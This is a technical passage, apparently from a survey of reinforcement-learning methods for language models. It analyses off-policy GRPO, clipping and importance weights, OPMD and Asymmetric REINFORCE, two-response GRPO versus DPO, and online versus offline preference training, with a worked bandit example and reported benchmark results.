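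Fully minimising the squared loss would have avoided the mistake. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.5, the minimiser is (0.075, 0.371, 0.554), which favours arm 3 for any data that include all three arms. A full solution keeps adjusting the log-ratios until rare pairs satisfy the condition as well as common ones. A single step moves furthest on the common pairs, and resetting the reference then returns the log-ratios to zero, so the next step doesn't correct the overshoot. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, the update has lost the KL term that would have kept the optimum in place without importance weights.

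The running example cannot fail this way because A is the only response with a positive advantage. If several responses were correct and all received a reward of 1, the update would converge to the one most common in the data. This would reduce the variety of answers without lowering the expected reward.

As remedies, Yao and colleagues propose limiting how far the update can move the policy or reweighting the data so that the update points in a better direction.

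### Clipping and importance weights in GRPO

Like PPO, GRPO gives each token an importance weight and limits the update by clipping. A token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive and its weight is above 1 + ε_high, or if its advantage is negative and its weight is below 1 − ε_low. The values of ε_high and ε_low can differ, but both are usually 0.2.

The PPO example from the first section separates the two mechanisms. The reference policy generated its one-token responses, the ratios for A, B and C are 2, 0.5 and 1, and the baseline is 0.2. The average steps are:

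| Clipping limits (low, high) | Importance weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | With or without | +0.032 | +0.016 | −0.048 |
| 0.6, 2.0 | Without | +0.160 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 0.6, 2.0 | With | +0.240 | −0.080 | −0.160 |

Under the narrow limits, only C still contributes, and its weight is 1, so the weights make no difference. Widening the limits lets A and B contribute again and makes the step several times longer.

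Yao and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and eight responses per prompt. They controlled how stale the training data was. In one setting, the model that generated responses received new parameters only every 16 updates, and each batch was used after a further delay of eight updates, so the responses were between 8 and 23 updates old. They compared GRPO with a version that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards and a third that also omits the importance weights. With both clipping limits at 0.2, all three performed almost identically. Plain REINFORCE, which has neither importance weights nor clipping, collapsed.

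They then widened the limits to 0.6 and 2.0 in the version without weights, which lets ratios move between 0.4 and 3 before clipping takes effect. Training became faster and stayed stable in every setting except one, a stress test in which the initial model had generated all the data. Raising the learning rate up to tenfold under the narrow limits did not close the gap, probably because narrow clipping discards more and more tokens as the data get older. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed similar patterns on ToolACE, a dataset of tool-use tasks. So did GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one length-normalised ratio per response. Its learning curves with and without importance weights mostly overlapped on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

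Which tokens are clipped also matters. Yao and colleagues tested a version that dropped every token whose ratio fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2, in either direction. It learned quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Unlike GRPO, this version discards updates that would correct a ratio that has moved in the wrong direction.

Other work supports the importance of clipping. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), removing clipping from off-policy GRPO made the gradient about 200 times as large, probably because unclipped importance weights can become extreme. Training can also fail without clipping when there are no importance weights, as plain REINFORCE did in Yao and colleagues' experiment. Even with clipping, however, the stale gradient pointed 47 degrees away from a fresh one, though the two had nearly the same length.

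The best clipping limits may differ between prompts. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rare correct answers to hard problems tend to have larger ratios, so fixed limits suppress some of the most useful updates. Adapting the limits to each response's advantage improved results for Qwen and Llama models on mathematics and coding.

The claim that "importance sampling is non-essential" applies only to the weights. The version without them still computes the ratio to decide which tokens to drop, so developers still need the behaviour policy's probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) examines training without these probabilities. The advantages in a group still add up to zero, but responses with positive and negative advantages can then contribute to the loss on different scales. One side may dominate, and training can become unstable.

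### Online policy mirror descent and Asymmetric REINFORCE

A penalty in the loss can take the place of clipping. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, trained a reasoning model with online policy mirror descent (OPMD), which starts from the same optimisation problem around a recent policy. Taking logarithms of the closed-form optimum gives

r − τ log Z − τ log ρ = 0

for every response, where ρ is the ratio to the policy that generated the batch. OPMD squares the left-hand side and replaces τ log Z with the mean reward. With responses from the example's current policy, the mean reward is 0.4, while τ log Z is 0.634 for τ = 0.5 and 0.424 for τ = 5, so the replacement is only accurate when τ is large. The resulting update is the average of

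[r − r̄ − τ log ρ] s(y)

Yao and colleagues interpret this update as REINFORCE plus the gradient of a penalty, (τ/2)(log ρ)². The mean reward is then a legitimate baseline in its own right, and the update no longer depends on a doubtful approximation of Z. This interpretation is less new than they suggest, since the Kimi Team also describe their update as a policy gradient with a mean baseline and a squared penalty.

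OPMD differs from CoPG in that its baseline leaves out the penalty. If the reference policy generates the example's data and training continues on that data with τ = 0.5, OPMD stops when A's probability is 0.53, while CoPG reaches the optimum of 0.649.

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) changes only the baseline, lowering it from r̄ to r̄ − δ (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025, *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*). This gives more weight to successes and less to failures. The motivation is that a model has less to learn from another policy's failures, which it might never produce itself. As the previous section described, the shift adds some imitation of the data to ordinary REINFORCE. Yao and colleagues show that, with many responses, this imitation acts as a penalty of δ KL(μ ‖ π_θ), where μ is the behaviour policy. When the policy is close to μ, this divergence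 is about half the average squared log-ratio, so OPMD and AsymRE with equal coefficients restrain it almost equally. Both methods worked on GSM8K with coefficients of 0.1, including with delayed data.

Arnal and colleagues prove where AsymRE ends up when each response has its own parameter and the data are unlimited. If the baseline V is below the mean reward V_μ of the data, the limit is

π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − c, 0) / (V_μ − V)

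with c chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. At V = V_μ, only the response with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V) survives, apart from ties. That result explains the failure in the bandit, and the formula shows what lower baselines would have done there:

| Baseline | Final policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (mean reward) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.800 |
| 0.48 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.800 |
| 0.28 | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.820 |
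| 0 | (0, 0.828, 0.172) | 0.834 |
| −0.42 | (0.126, 0.732, 0.142) | 0.728 |

No baseline at or below the mean reward makes arm 3 the most probable in a single round. Lowering the baseline keeps arm 3's probability above zero, and new data from the improved policy can then raise it. With a baseline of 0, each round multiplies every arm's probability by its reward and normalises, so arm 3 overtakes arm 2 after nine rounds. Arnal and colleagues prove that every round with a baseline below the mean raises expected reward, and that a low enough baseline eventually leads to the best response. Very low baselines slow progress.

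In another interpretation, from Cao and colleagues, AsymRE with a KL penalty is equivalent under certain conditions to maximising reward against the most pessimistic reward model that still fits the data. This discourages the policy from relying on responses the data hardly cover.

Arnal and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning tasks, and again recommend a conservative baseline for off-policy data. Results from another paper, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), are more mixed. After training on stale responses, AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It did better on four of them, including GSM8K (85.8% against 80.4%), but worse on the AMC and AIME competition problems, where the largest gap was on AMC 2023 (58.8% against 63.3%).

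### Reweighting the data

Some developers discard some failed responses before training, or give successful ones extra weight. In the on-policy account, both practices bias the gradient. The pairwise loss allows both, because its minimiser stays the same when some pairs have more weight than others, as long as the weights still connect all the responses.

Yao and colleagues tested two schemes. The first randomly drops failures from a group until they no longer outnumber the successes, then recomputes the mean reward. The second multiplies each response's contribution by the exponential of its advantage. It amounts to pairwise reweighting plus some imitation, as in AsymRE, but imitates high-reward responses more strongly. On GSM8K, both schemes performed about as well as REINFORCE with wide clipping limits. In training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a larger set of mathematics problems, exponential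 weighting also achieved higher reward than GRPO at a similar divergence from the initial model.

Reweighting may not correct a badly skewed dataset. In the bandit, exponential weights would leave arm 2 at 88% and arm 3 at 12%. This is better than losing arm 3 entirely, but the policy still chooses the wrong arm most of the time.

### The on-policy account and its guarantees

In the standard account, importance weights justify training on stale data. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) confirms that exact weights for whole responses remove the bias from an old behaviour policy, provided there is no clipping and the advantage does not depend on that policy. Practical GRPO meets neither condition, because it clips and computes the advantage using the mean and standard deviation of the stale responses' rewards.

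Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, keep the importance weights and ask when GRPO with stale responses still improves the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that moving from the current policy π_t to a new policy π changes expected reward by at least

G(π) − 2[(1 − σ)/σ] TV(π, μ) − 2 TV(π_t, μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the behaviour policy μ, and G(π) is the importance-weighted average advantage, which equals the difference in expected reward between π and μ divided by σ. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Because of the last term, the behaviour policy must stay close to the current one. The factor (1 − σ)/σ grows without limit as the responses to a prompt approach all correct or all wrong, which is why Mroueh and colleagues argue for leaving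 such prompts out.

The bound is a weaker guarantee than it looks. If the example's reference is both π_t and μ, and its trained policy is π, then expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4, σ is 0.4 and the distance is 0.2, so the bound is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Apart from the effect of a small constant that GRPO adds to the variance, the bound can never be positive, because expected reward cannot change by more than the distance and σ cannot exceed 1/2 for rewards between 0 and 1. For these rewards, the proof permits halving both factors of 2, which gives 0.2 in the example, the true improvement. The advice to keep the policies close does not depend on these factors.

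Mroueh and colleagues updated the response-generating model only once every ten training steps. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, training was stable and reached 50% accuracy. On-policy GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45%, but it also reached 50% when groups whose responses all earned the same reward were left out. Such groups were probably common, because the responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them very similar. Stale data therefore did no harm, but they gave no clear advantage. For a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, both variants raised the best score on AIME 2024 from 29% to 32%, and on MATH-500 from 83% to 87%.

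These results are compatible with either account. Responses at most nine updates old come from a policy close to the current one, so the bound's condition plausibly holds, and removing importance weights near 1 would make little difference. Yao and colleagues' tests with older data are more direct evidence against the conventional clipping limits, but they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't formally guarantee improvement or convergence. They also tested only responses from earlier versions of the same model, not text by experts or other models.

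## GRPO with two responses per prompt, compared with DPO

Group-relative REINFORCE subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also divides by the group's standard deviation. For G responses to one prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ_r

where r̄ is the mean of the G rewards and σ_r their standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective:

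(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ)

Here |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρᵢₜ is the ratio of token t's probability under the current policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. The original version also subtracts a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, but many later versions omit this penalty.

### Correct responses minus wrong ones

Suppose that a checker gives correct responses a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and that a fraction p̂ of the group is correct. Then σ_r = √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂), and each wrong one has −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Multiplying these by the fractions p̂ and 1 − p̂ gives total weights of σ_r and −σ_r. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, therefore rewrite the objective as

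σ_r × (mean clipped ratio of correct responses − mean clipped ratio of wrong responses)

where a response's ratio is the average over its tokens. Leaving aside the division by length, the first update on a batch is σ_r(s̄₊ − s̄₋), where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the mean score functions of the correct and wrong responses. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for any group size.

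In the running example, the group A, B, C, C has one correct response, so σ_r is 0.433. The difference between the mean score functions is (1, −0.333, −0.667). The GRPO step is σ_r times this difference, or (0.433, −0.144, −0.289). The previous section's step, which wasn't divided by σ_r, is σ_r² times the difference, or (0.1875, −0.0625, −0.125). Dividing by σ_r therefore keeps the direction of each prompt's step but changes how much each prompt counts in a batch.

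### The contrast as a control variate

The usual explanation of GRPO is that the group mean estimates the expected reward, which is a good baseline, so larger groups should work better. Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it contrasts correct and wrong responses, and that this contrast acts as a control variate. A control variate is a noisy quantity that one subtracts from another because their errors tend to move together.

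Their argument starts with an arbitrary baseline b. The group's gradient is then proportional to g₊ − c g₋, where g₊ and g₋ are the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses and c depends on b. Setting b to the group mean makes c exactly 1. The variance of the difference is

Var(g₊ − c g₋) = Var(g₊) + c² Var(g₋) − 2c Cov(g₊, g₋)

This is no larger than Var(g₊) if the covariance is positive and c lies between 0 and 2Cov(g₊, g₋)/Var(g₋). The best choice, c = Cov(g₊, g₋)/Var(g₋), gives

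Var(g₊ − c g₋) = (1 − correlation²) Var(g₊)

In GRPO, c is always 1, so it cannot be tuned to minimise the variance. If g₊ and g₋ have equal variances, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − correlation) Var(g₊). With a correlation of 0.8, this is 40% of Var(g₊), close to the 36% that the optimal c would give. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 40% larger than Var(g₊).

Wu and colleagues expect a sizeable positive correlation between the gradients of a correct and a wrong response because one model writes both to the same prompt, but they do not measure it, and there are reasons to doubt it. The model samples its responses to a given prompt independently, so for that prompt the gradients are uncorrelated. Any correlation has to come from differences between prompts, and it is more likely to be negative. Score functions average to zero under the current policy, so the mean score function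 of the wrong responses points in exactly the opposite direction to that of the correct ones. In the example, A's score function is (0.6, −0.2, −0.4), and the average over wrong responses is (−0.4, 0.133, 0.267). Subtracting the second from the first makes the expected step longer but does not cancel shared noise.

The baseline explanation gives more precise predictions. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) study GRPO without the division by σ_r. They prove that the squared error of its gradient estimate equals the error with the exact expected reward as the baseline, plus a term that shrinks like 1/G². That extra term can be large for small groups. The next table gives the exact variance in the running example when the current policy generates 16 responses:

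| Use of the 16 responses | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.0084 |
| Eight pairs | 0.0188 |
| Two groups of 8 | 0.0058 |
| One group of 16 | 0.0046 |
| Exact expected reward as baseline | 0.0036 |

Eight pairs have four times the variance of one group of 16, and more than twice the variance of using no baseline. But smaller groups allow a batch of fixed size to include more prompts, an advantage that a comparison on a single prompt cannot show. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best group size balances these two effects and depends on the data and the model, but not on the length of training.

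### Groups of two

If exactly one of the two responses is correct, the rewards have mean ½ and standard deviation ½, so the advantages are +1 for the correct response and −1 for the incorrect one. If both are correct or both are wrong, the advantages are zero. The first update on a mixed pair is ½(s₊ − s₋), again ignoring response length. DPO's first step on the same pair is this update multiplied by β.

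With two responses, each graded right or wrong, GRPO is also identical to leave-one-out REINFORCE, so it follows the gradient of the success rate p. GRPO with larger groups does not follow this gradient. Wu and colleagues show that the average advantage of a response with reward r is r − p for pairs and (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)) for very large groups. They regard the extra factor as a design choice and its usefulness as an open question.

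The factor gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Bay and Yearick tested its effect on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single parameter that sets its success rate. GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled. In the same kind of model, the average step from a pair of responses is half as long as that from a very large group when the success rate is 50%, but only 30% as long when the success rate is 10%.

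### The experiment

Wu and colleagues compared GRPO with two and 16 responses per prompt on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The training problems came from MATH or from a sample of 7,500 problems in DAPO-Math-17k, and each run made ten passes over them. Each batch had 512 responses, either 16 for each of 32 prompts or two for each of 256. Because the two-response runs had fewer updates, they used a learning rate eight times as high.

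They then sampled 32 answers to every problem in five benchmarks: MATH-500, AMC 2023, Minerva Math, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench. This table averages the accuracy over the five:

| Model and training problems | Before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | Hours, groups of 2 | Hours, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
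| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 | 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that pairs retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses (150,000 instead of 1.2 million) and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% compares final scores, which include what the models could do before training. Pairs retained about 94% of the improvement in the averages above, which is still a good result for an eighth of the responses.

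The runs had equal numbers of passes but unequal budgets, so the table doesn't show which group size makes better use of the same budget. A longer run on MATH is more informative: when the researchers replaced uninformative pairs with new ones, pairs reached higher scores in less time than groups of 16. Pairs also worked on geometry problems with images and on code generation.

Other results are less favourable to very small groups. *When Right Meets Wrong*, by Li, Lan and Qi (2026), tests plain GRPO with groups of two and eight. For Qwen3-4B, the average score over four mathematics benchmarks was 64.5% before this training, 65.0% with pairs and 66.2% with groups of eight. Pairs again reached 98% of the score for groups of eight, but achieved only about a third of the improvement. For Phi-4-mini, pairs achieved nearly two thirds of the improvement.

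In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight, and the model learned faster with larger groups. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trains a model to use a search engine, reducing the group size from five to three lowered performance by 0.9 points. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) attributes GRPO's gains from larger groups mainly to having fewer groups without a contrast. But group size made little difference in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), where a model that locates items on a computer screen averaged 63.4%, 63.3% and 63.5% with groups of four, eight and 32.

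### Hard prompts

A group is informative only if it contains both correct and wrong responses, which happens with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For hard prompts, this probability is much lower for a pair than for a group of 16:

| Success rate | One pair | One group of 16 | At least one of eight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 80% |
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 15% |

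The last two columns are almost equal because they use the same number of responses. Wu and colleagues make this point about the chance of finding a correct answer. They add that the eight pairs could do slightly better, because the policy can improve between pairs.

This reassurance applies only when the total number of responses is the same, but it differed in the main experiment. Over ten passes, training with pairs generated 20 responses per prompt, and training with groups of 16 generated 160. If the success rate on a prompt stays at 1%, the chance of getting at least one informative group is 18% with ten pairs and 80% with ten groups of 16. The results on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark for most of the models, leave it unclear how much this matters. The distilled model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with pairs, and 56.4% after training with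 groups of 16. But the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH did better with pairs, at 38.9% against 34.2%.

Even for groups of eight, an ordinary size, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% would be uninformative, based on recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. Developers can discard these groups and sample others, as in the longer run on MATH, but generating the discarded responses still uses compute.

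### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

Wu and colleagues kept the subtitle "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO" when they revised *It Takes Two* in January 2026. GRPO and DPO both raise the probability of better responses and lower that of worse ones, and the pairwise equivalence in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* is based on this similarity.

The formal claim in *It Takes Two* is weaker than its subtitle. Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient has a term for positive responses minus a term for negative ones, with any coefficients on the tokens. They prove that GRPO and DPO both fit this definition, but many other methods fit it too. For example, if correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 0.3 gives them weights of 0.7 and −0.3, so it is also contrastive. The definition doesn't require the coefficients to be positive, so plain REINFORCE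 also fits it, with a coefficient of zero for wrong responses.

DPO also reduces a pair's weight as the policy separates the two responses, whereas two-response GRPO always gives a mixed pair from a new batch a weight of ½. GRPO slows down because mixed pairs become rarer as the policy improves. In the example, they make up 48% of draws when A's probability is 0.4, but only 2% when its probability is 0.99.

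GRPO's contrast also lacks DPO's fixed reference, so without a separate KL penalty nothing keeps the policy near the starting model. The previous section covers how clipping and importance weights affect steps within a batch. DPO can learn from a fixed set of human judgements, but GRPO needs a supply of new responses and a way to score them.

The subtitle can mislead readers about the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two-response objective as approximately DPO's logistic loss, with the behaviour policy as the reference. Wu and colleagues' objective has the same gradient direction as that loss for a pair at the start of a batch, but it is linear in the ratios and contains no logistic function. The guide also says that pairs match or exceed groups of 16 on most benchmarks, but in Wu and colleagues' results, pairs had the higher average accuracy in only six of 25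 comparisons.

### Adding DPO's missing parts to GRPO

Three methods from 2026 start from the contrastive form and add something that GRPO lacks. ConSPO, which *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces, adds a weight that depends on how well the policy already separates the responses. It scores each response by ℓ, its average log-probability per token. For each correct response, it maximises

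τ log [ exp(ℓ₊/τ) / (exp(ℓ₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)) ]

where the sum runs over the wrong responses in the group and τ is a temperature. With one correct and one wrong response, the weight is σ(−(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/τ). This is DPO's factor with 1/τ in place of β, except that the scores are averaged over tokens and there is no reference policy. With several wrong responses, the most probable ones receive the largest downward push. ConSPO also subtracts a small margin from ℓ₊, which grows during training, so that the weight falls more slowly.

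On seven mathematics benchmarks, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 44.4% with ConSPO and 40.0% with GRPO. The best of the other methods reached 42.8%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, ConSPO raised the average from 60.2% to 63.0%. Replacing the softmax with a plain difference of scores lowered the smaller model's average to 42.7%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

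The shrinking weight is unlikely to explain this gain, though. The experiments used τ = 10, so if a correct response is more probable than a wrong one by 0.5 per token, the weight is 0.488 instead of 0.5. The softmax also changes how much each group counts. With weights this flat, the correct responses in a group of eight have a total weight of about 0.88 if one is correct and 0.5 if seven are. In GRPO the total is 0.33 in both cases. ConSPO therefore emphasises hard prompts, and the comparison with the plain difference does not separate this effect from that of the shrinking weight.

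Yari and Koto (2026), in *AMIR-GRPO*, add both the shrinking weight and the fixed reference. They keep the GRPO objective and add a DPO term, log σ(βh), for each pair in a group whose rewards differ by more than a threshold. Here h uses log-probabilities averaged over tokens. The responses still come from the model being trained, so no one has to label pairs. The researchers trained three models on GSM8K with groups of eight and rewarded correctness, format and well-calibrated confidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct, with GRPO first and AMIR-GRPO second:

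| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |

The added term made almost no difference on GSM8K, the training task, but accuracy rose on the harder benchmarks. Some of these gains come from very few answers. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the researchers sampled eight answers to each, so the rise from 0.8% to 2.1% is three more correct answers out of 240.

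The third method, bilateral context conditioning, adds information that neither GRPO nor DPO uses. During training, Li and colleagues put the wrong responses into the prompt when they compute the probability of a correct one, and the correct responses when they compute the probability of a wrong one. At test time the model receives only the original prompt. On four mathematics benchmarks, the method raised plain GRPO's scores by 0.6 to 1.9 points with groups of eight and by 0.3 to 1.3 points with pairs. When they added it to five GRPO variants, nearly all scores rose, but two fell by 0.1 points.

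The modified ratio no longer compares two policies on the same prompt, because the numerator includes the other responses as context and the denominator does not. The ratio can therefore differ from 1 before the policy has changed. It does not correct for off-policy sampling, and clipping can remove a response's gradient merely because the extra context changed its probability.

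## Training pairs that do not come from the current model

GRPO builds its pairs from responses the model has just generated. Ordinary DPO uses the same pairs throughout training, even though each step moves the model further from the source of those responses. Differentiating the DPO loss for pairs drawn from the current model shows the effect of this difference.

### The term that ordinary DPO omits

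Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher, carries out this calculation in a blog post, *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*. Suppose the model generates both y and y′, and a person or a program labels the better one. The expected loss is

Σ π_θ(y|x) π_θ(y′|x) ℓ(y, y′), with ℓ = −log σ(βh)

where the sum runs over all pairs. The parameters affect it in two ways, through the loss on each pair and through how often the model produces that pair. The product rule and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π give the gradient:

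the average of ∇ℓ + ℓ [s(y) + s(y′)] over pairs drawn from π_θ

The part with ∇ℓ is the ordinary DPO gradient. The rest is the loss times the sum of the two score functions. Gradient descent subtracts this term, which lowers the probability of both responses, especially where the loss is high. Subtracting the mean loss from ℓ doesn't change the term's average, because score functions average to zero under the current policy. With the mean subtracted, the update from this term raises the probability of pairs with below-average loss and lowers that of pairs with above-average loss. Some signs in Cho's post are reversed, but this result agrees with the post's interpretation that the model becomes more likely to produce responses with low DPO loss.

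Cho considers the omitted term extremely important, but a pair can be easy to rank without containing a good response. In the running example, with averaged labels, the ordinary DPO step in the logits is (0.028, 0.002, −0.030), and the omitted term adds about (0.009, 0, −0.009), which also favours the correct response A. At the optimal policy, (0.649, 0.176, 0.176), the ordinary step is zero for every pair, but the omitted term lowers A's logit by 0.015 and raises those of B and C by 0.0075 each. This happens because the policy now mostly produces A, so both right and wrong answers are usually paired with an A. People agree on the comparison 73% of the time when the other answer is wrong, but the label is random when both answers are A.

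More generally, if only the difference between correct and wrong matters and a is the probability of a correct answer, a pair has one correct and one wrong answer with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = ½, so including the omitted term would push the model towards being right half the time. CoPG doesn't have this problem because its loss at the optimum is zero for every pair, whereas the DPO loss at the optimum equals the entropy of the labels, which is high wherever people disagree. Leaving the term out is therefore the better choice for maximising J.

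In online DPO, the model generates fresh pairs, and a reward model or another judge labels them. Developers then compute the gradient of the DPO loss as if the pairs were fixed, leaving out the term that accounts for how updating the model changes the pairs it generates.

### Correcting old pairs takes two ratios

If generating and labelling new pairs is too expensive, importance sampling can in principle make old ones stand in for them. Both responses came from the behaviour policy μ, so each pair needs the weight

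[π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)] × [π_θ(y′|x)/μ(y′|x)]

If the reference policy generated the example's data, the pair (A, B) has a weight of 2 × 0.5 = 1, (A, C) has 2 and (B, C) has 0.5. The factor σ(−βh) in the DPO gradient depends on the quotient of the two ratios (4 for (A, B)) rather than their product, so it does not supply this correction.

Multiplying the two responses' weights makes the variance much higher. If the responses are drawn independently, the average squared weight of a pair is the square of the average for one response, here 1.3² = 1.69. If a response has 500 tokens, and each token's ratio varies independently with a variance of only 0.01, the average squared weight is 1.01^500 ≈ 145 for a response and 1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000 for a pair. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old samples by this average gives the equivalent number of fresh samples. By that measure, 10,000 old responses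 are equivalent to about 69 fresh ones, and 10,000 old pairs are equivalent to less than one fresh pair.

Cho recommends drawing new pairs as often as the budget allows and weighting the existing pairs between draws, but says both are hard. If the responses describe molecules, for instance, someone has to synthesise them to learn which is better. The post contains no experiments, but others had begun to compare old and new pairs directly.

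### Online and offline training compared

Fresh pairs might not help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the IPO loss on four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, treated its preferences as the truth, and used it to relabel all the data. In the offline setting, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from these pairs. In the online setting, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the same pairs and then labelled the responses the policy generated.

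They compared win rates against a fixed strong policy at equal divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, although the difference was small for harmlessness and chat. Offline training had the benefit of a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while online training used one setting that earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

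Tang and colleagues then tried to explain the gap. To test whether the online policy had won because it saw a wider range of responses, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. This brought little improvement except on the chat data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need to be only roughly up to date. Response quality did not explain the gap either. Pairs written by the final online policy, which had a high win rate, made the offline policy only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

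The offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs with 60–70% accuracy, whereas the online policies were just below 50%. The online policies did not rank even their own responses significantly better than chance. They nevertheless wrote better answers, which is further evidence that a model can improve without producing easily ranked pairs.

The result depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, shuffled online data did about as well as online training. Lowering the probability of responses seems to require data from the current model. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

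*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared families of methods on bandits, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad responses both helped, and their benefits added up. Supervised training on preferred responses spreads probability across all of them and shifts it slowly, while methods that use either technique quickly concentrate it on a few high-reward responses. The difference matters most when good responses are rare under the reference policy. When the reference already produces them often, offline supervised training can be enough.

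A later experiment controls more of the differences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, used the DPO loss for both kinds of training, with the same starting model, human preference data and settings. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the human data, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o then compared the trained Pythia models' summaries with human ones. The table gives the percentage of wins, averaged over three runs:

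| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human data | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the human data, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO gained about six points over offline DPO with the same number of updates and no new human labels. Gao and colleagues found gains of similar size from fresh pairs on the same task. But the runs differ in more than the source of the responses. The best and worst of 25 samples are probably further apart than two responses in the human data. In the last row, the DPO policy also becomes the new reference, so the penalty allows the model to move further from the fine-tuned model than it would in two passes over the human data.

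### Is checking easier to learn than writing?

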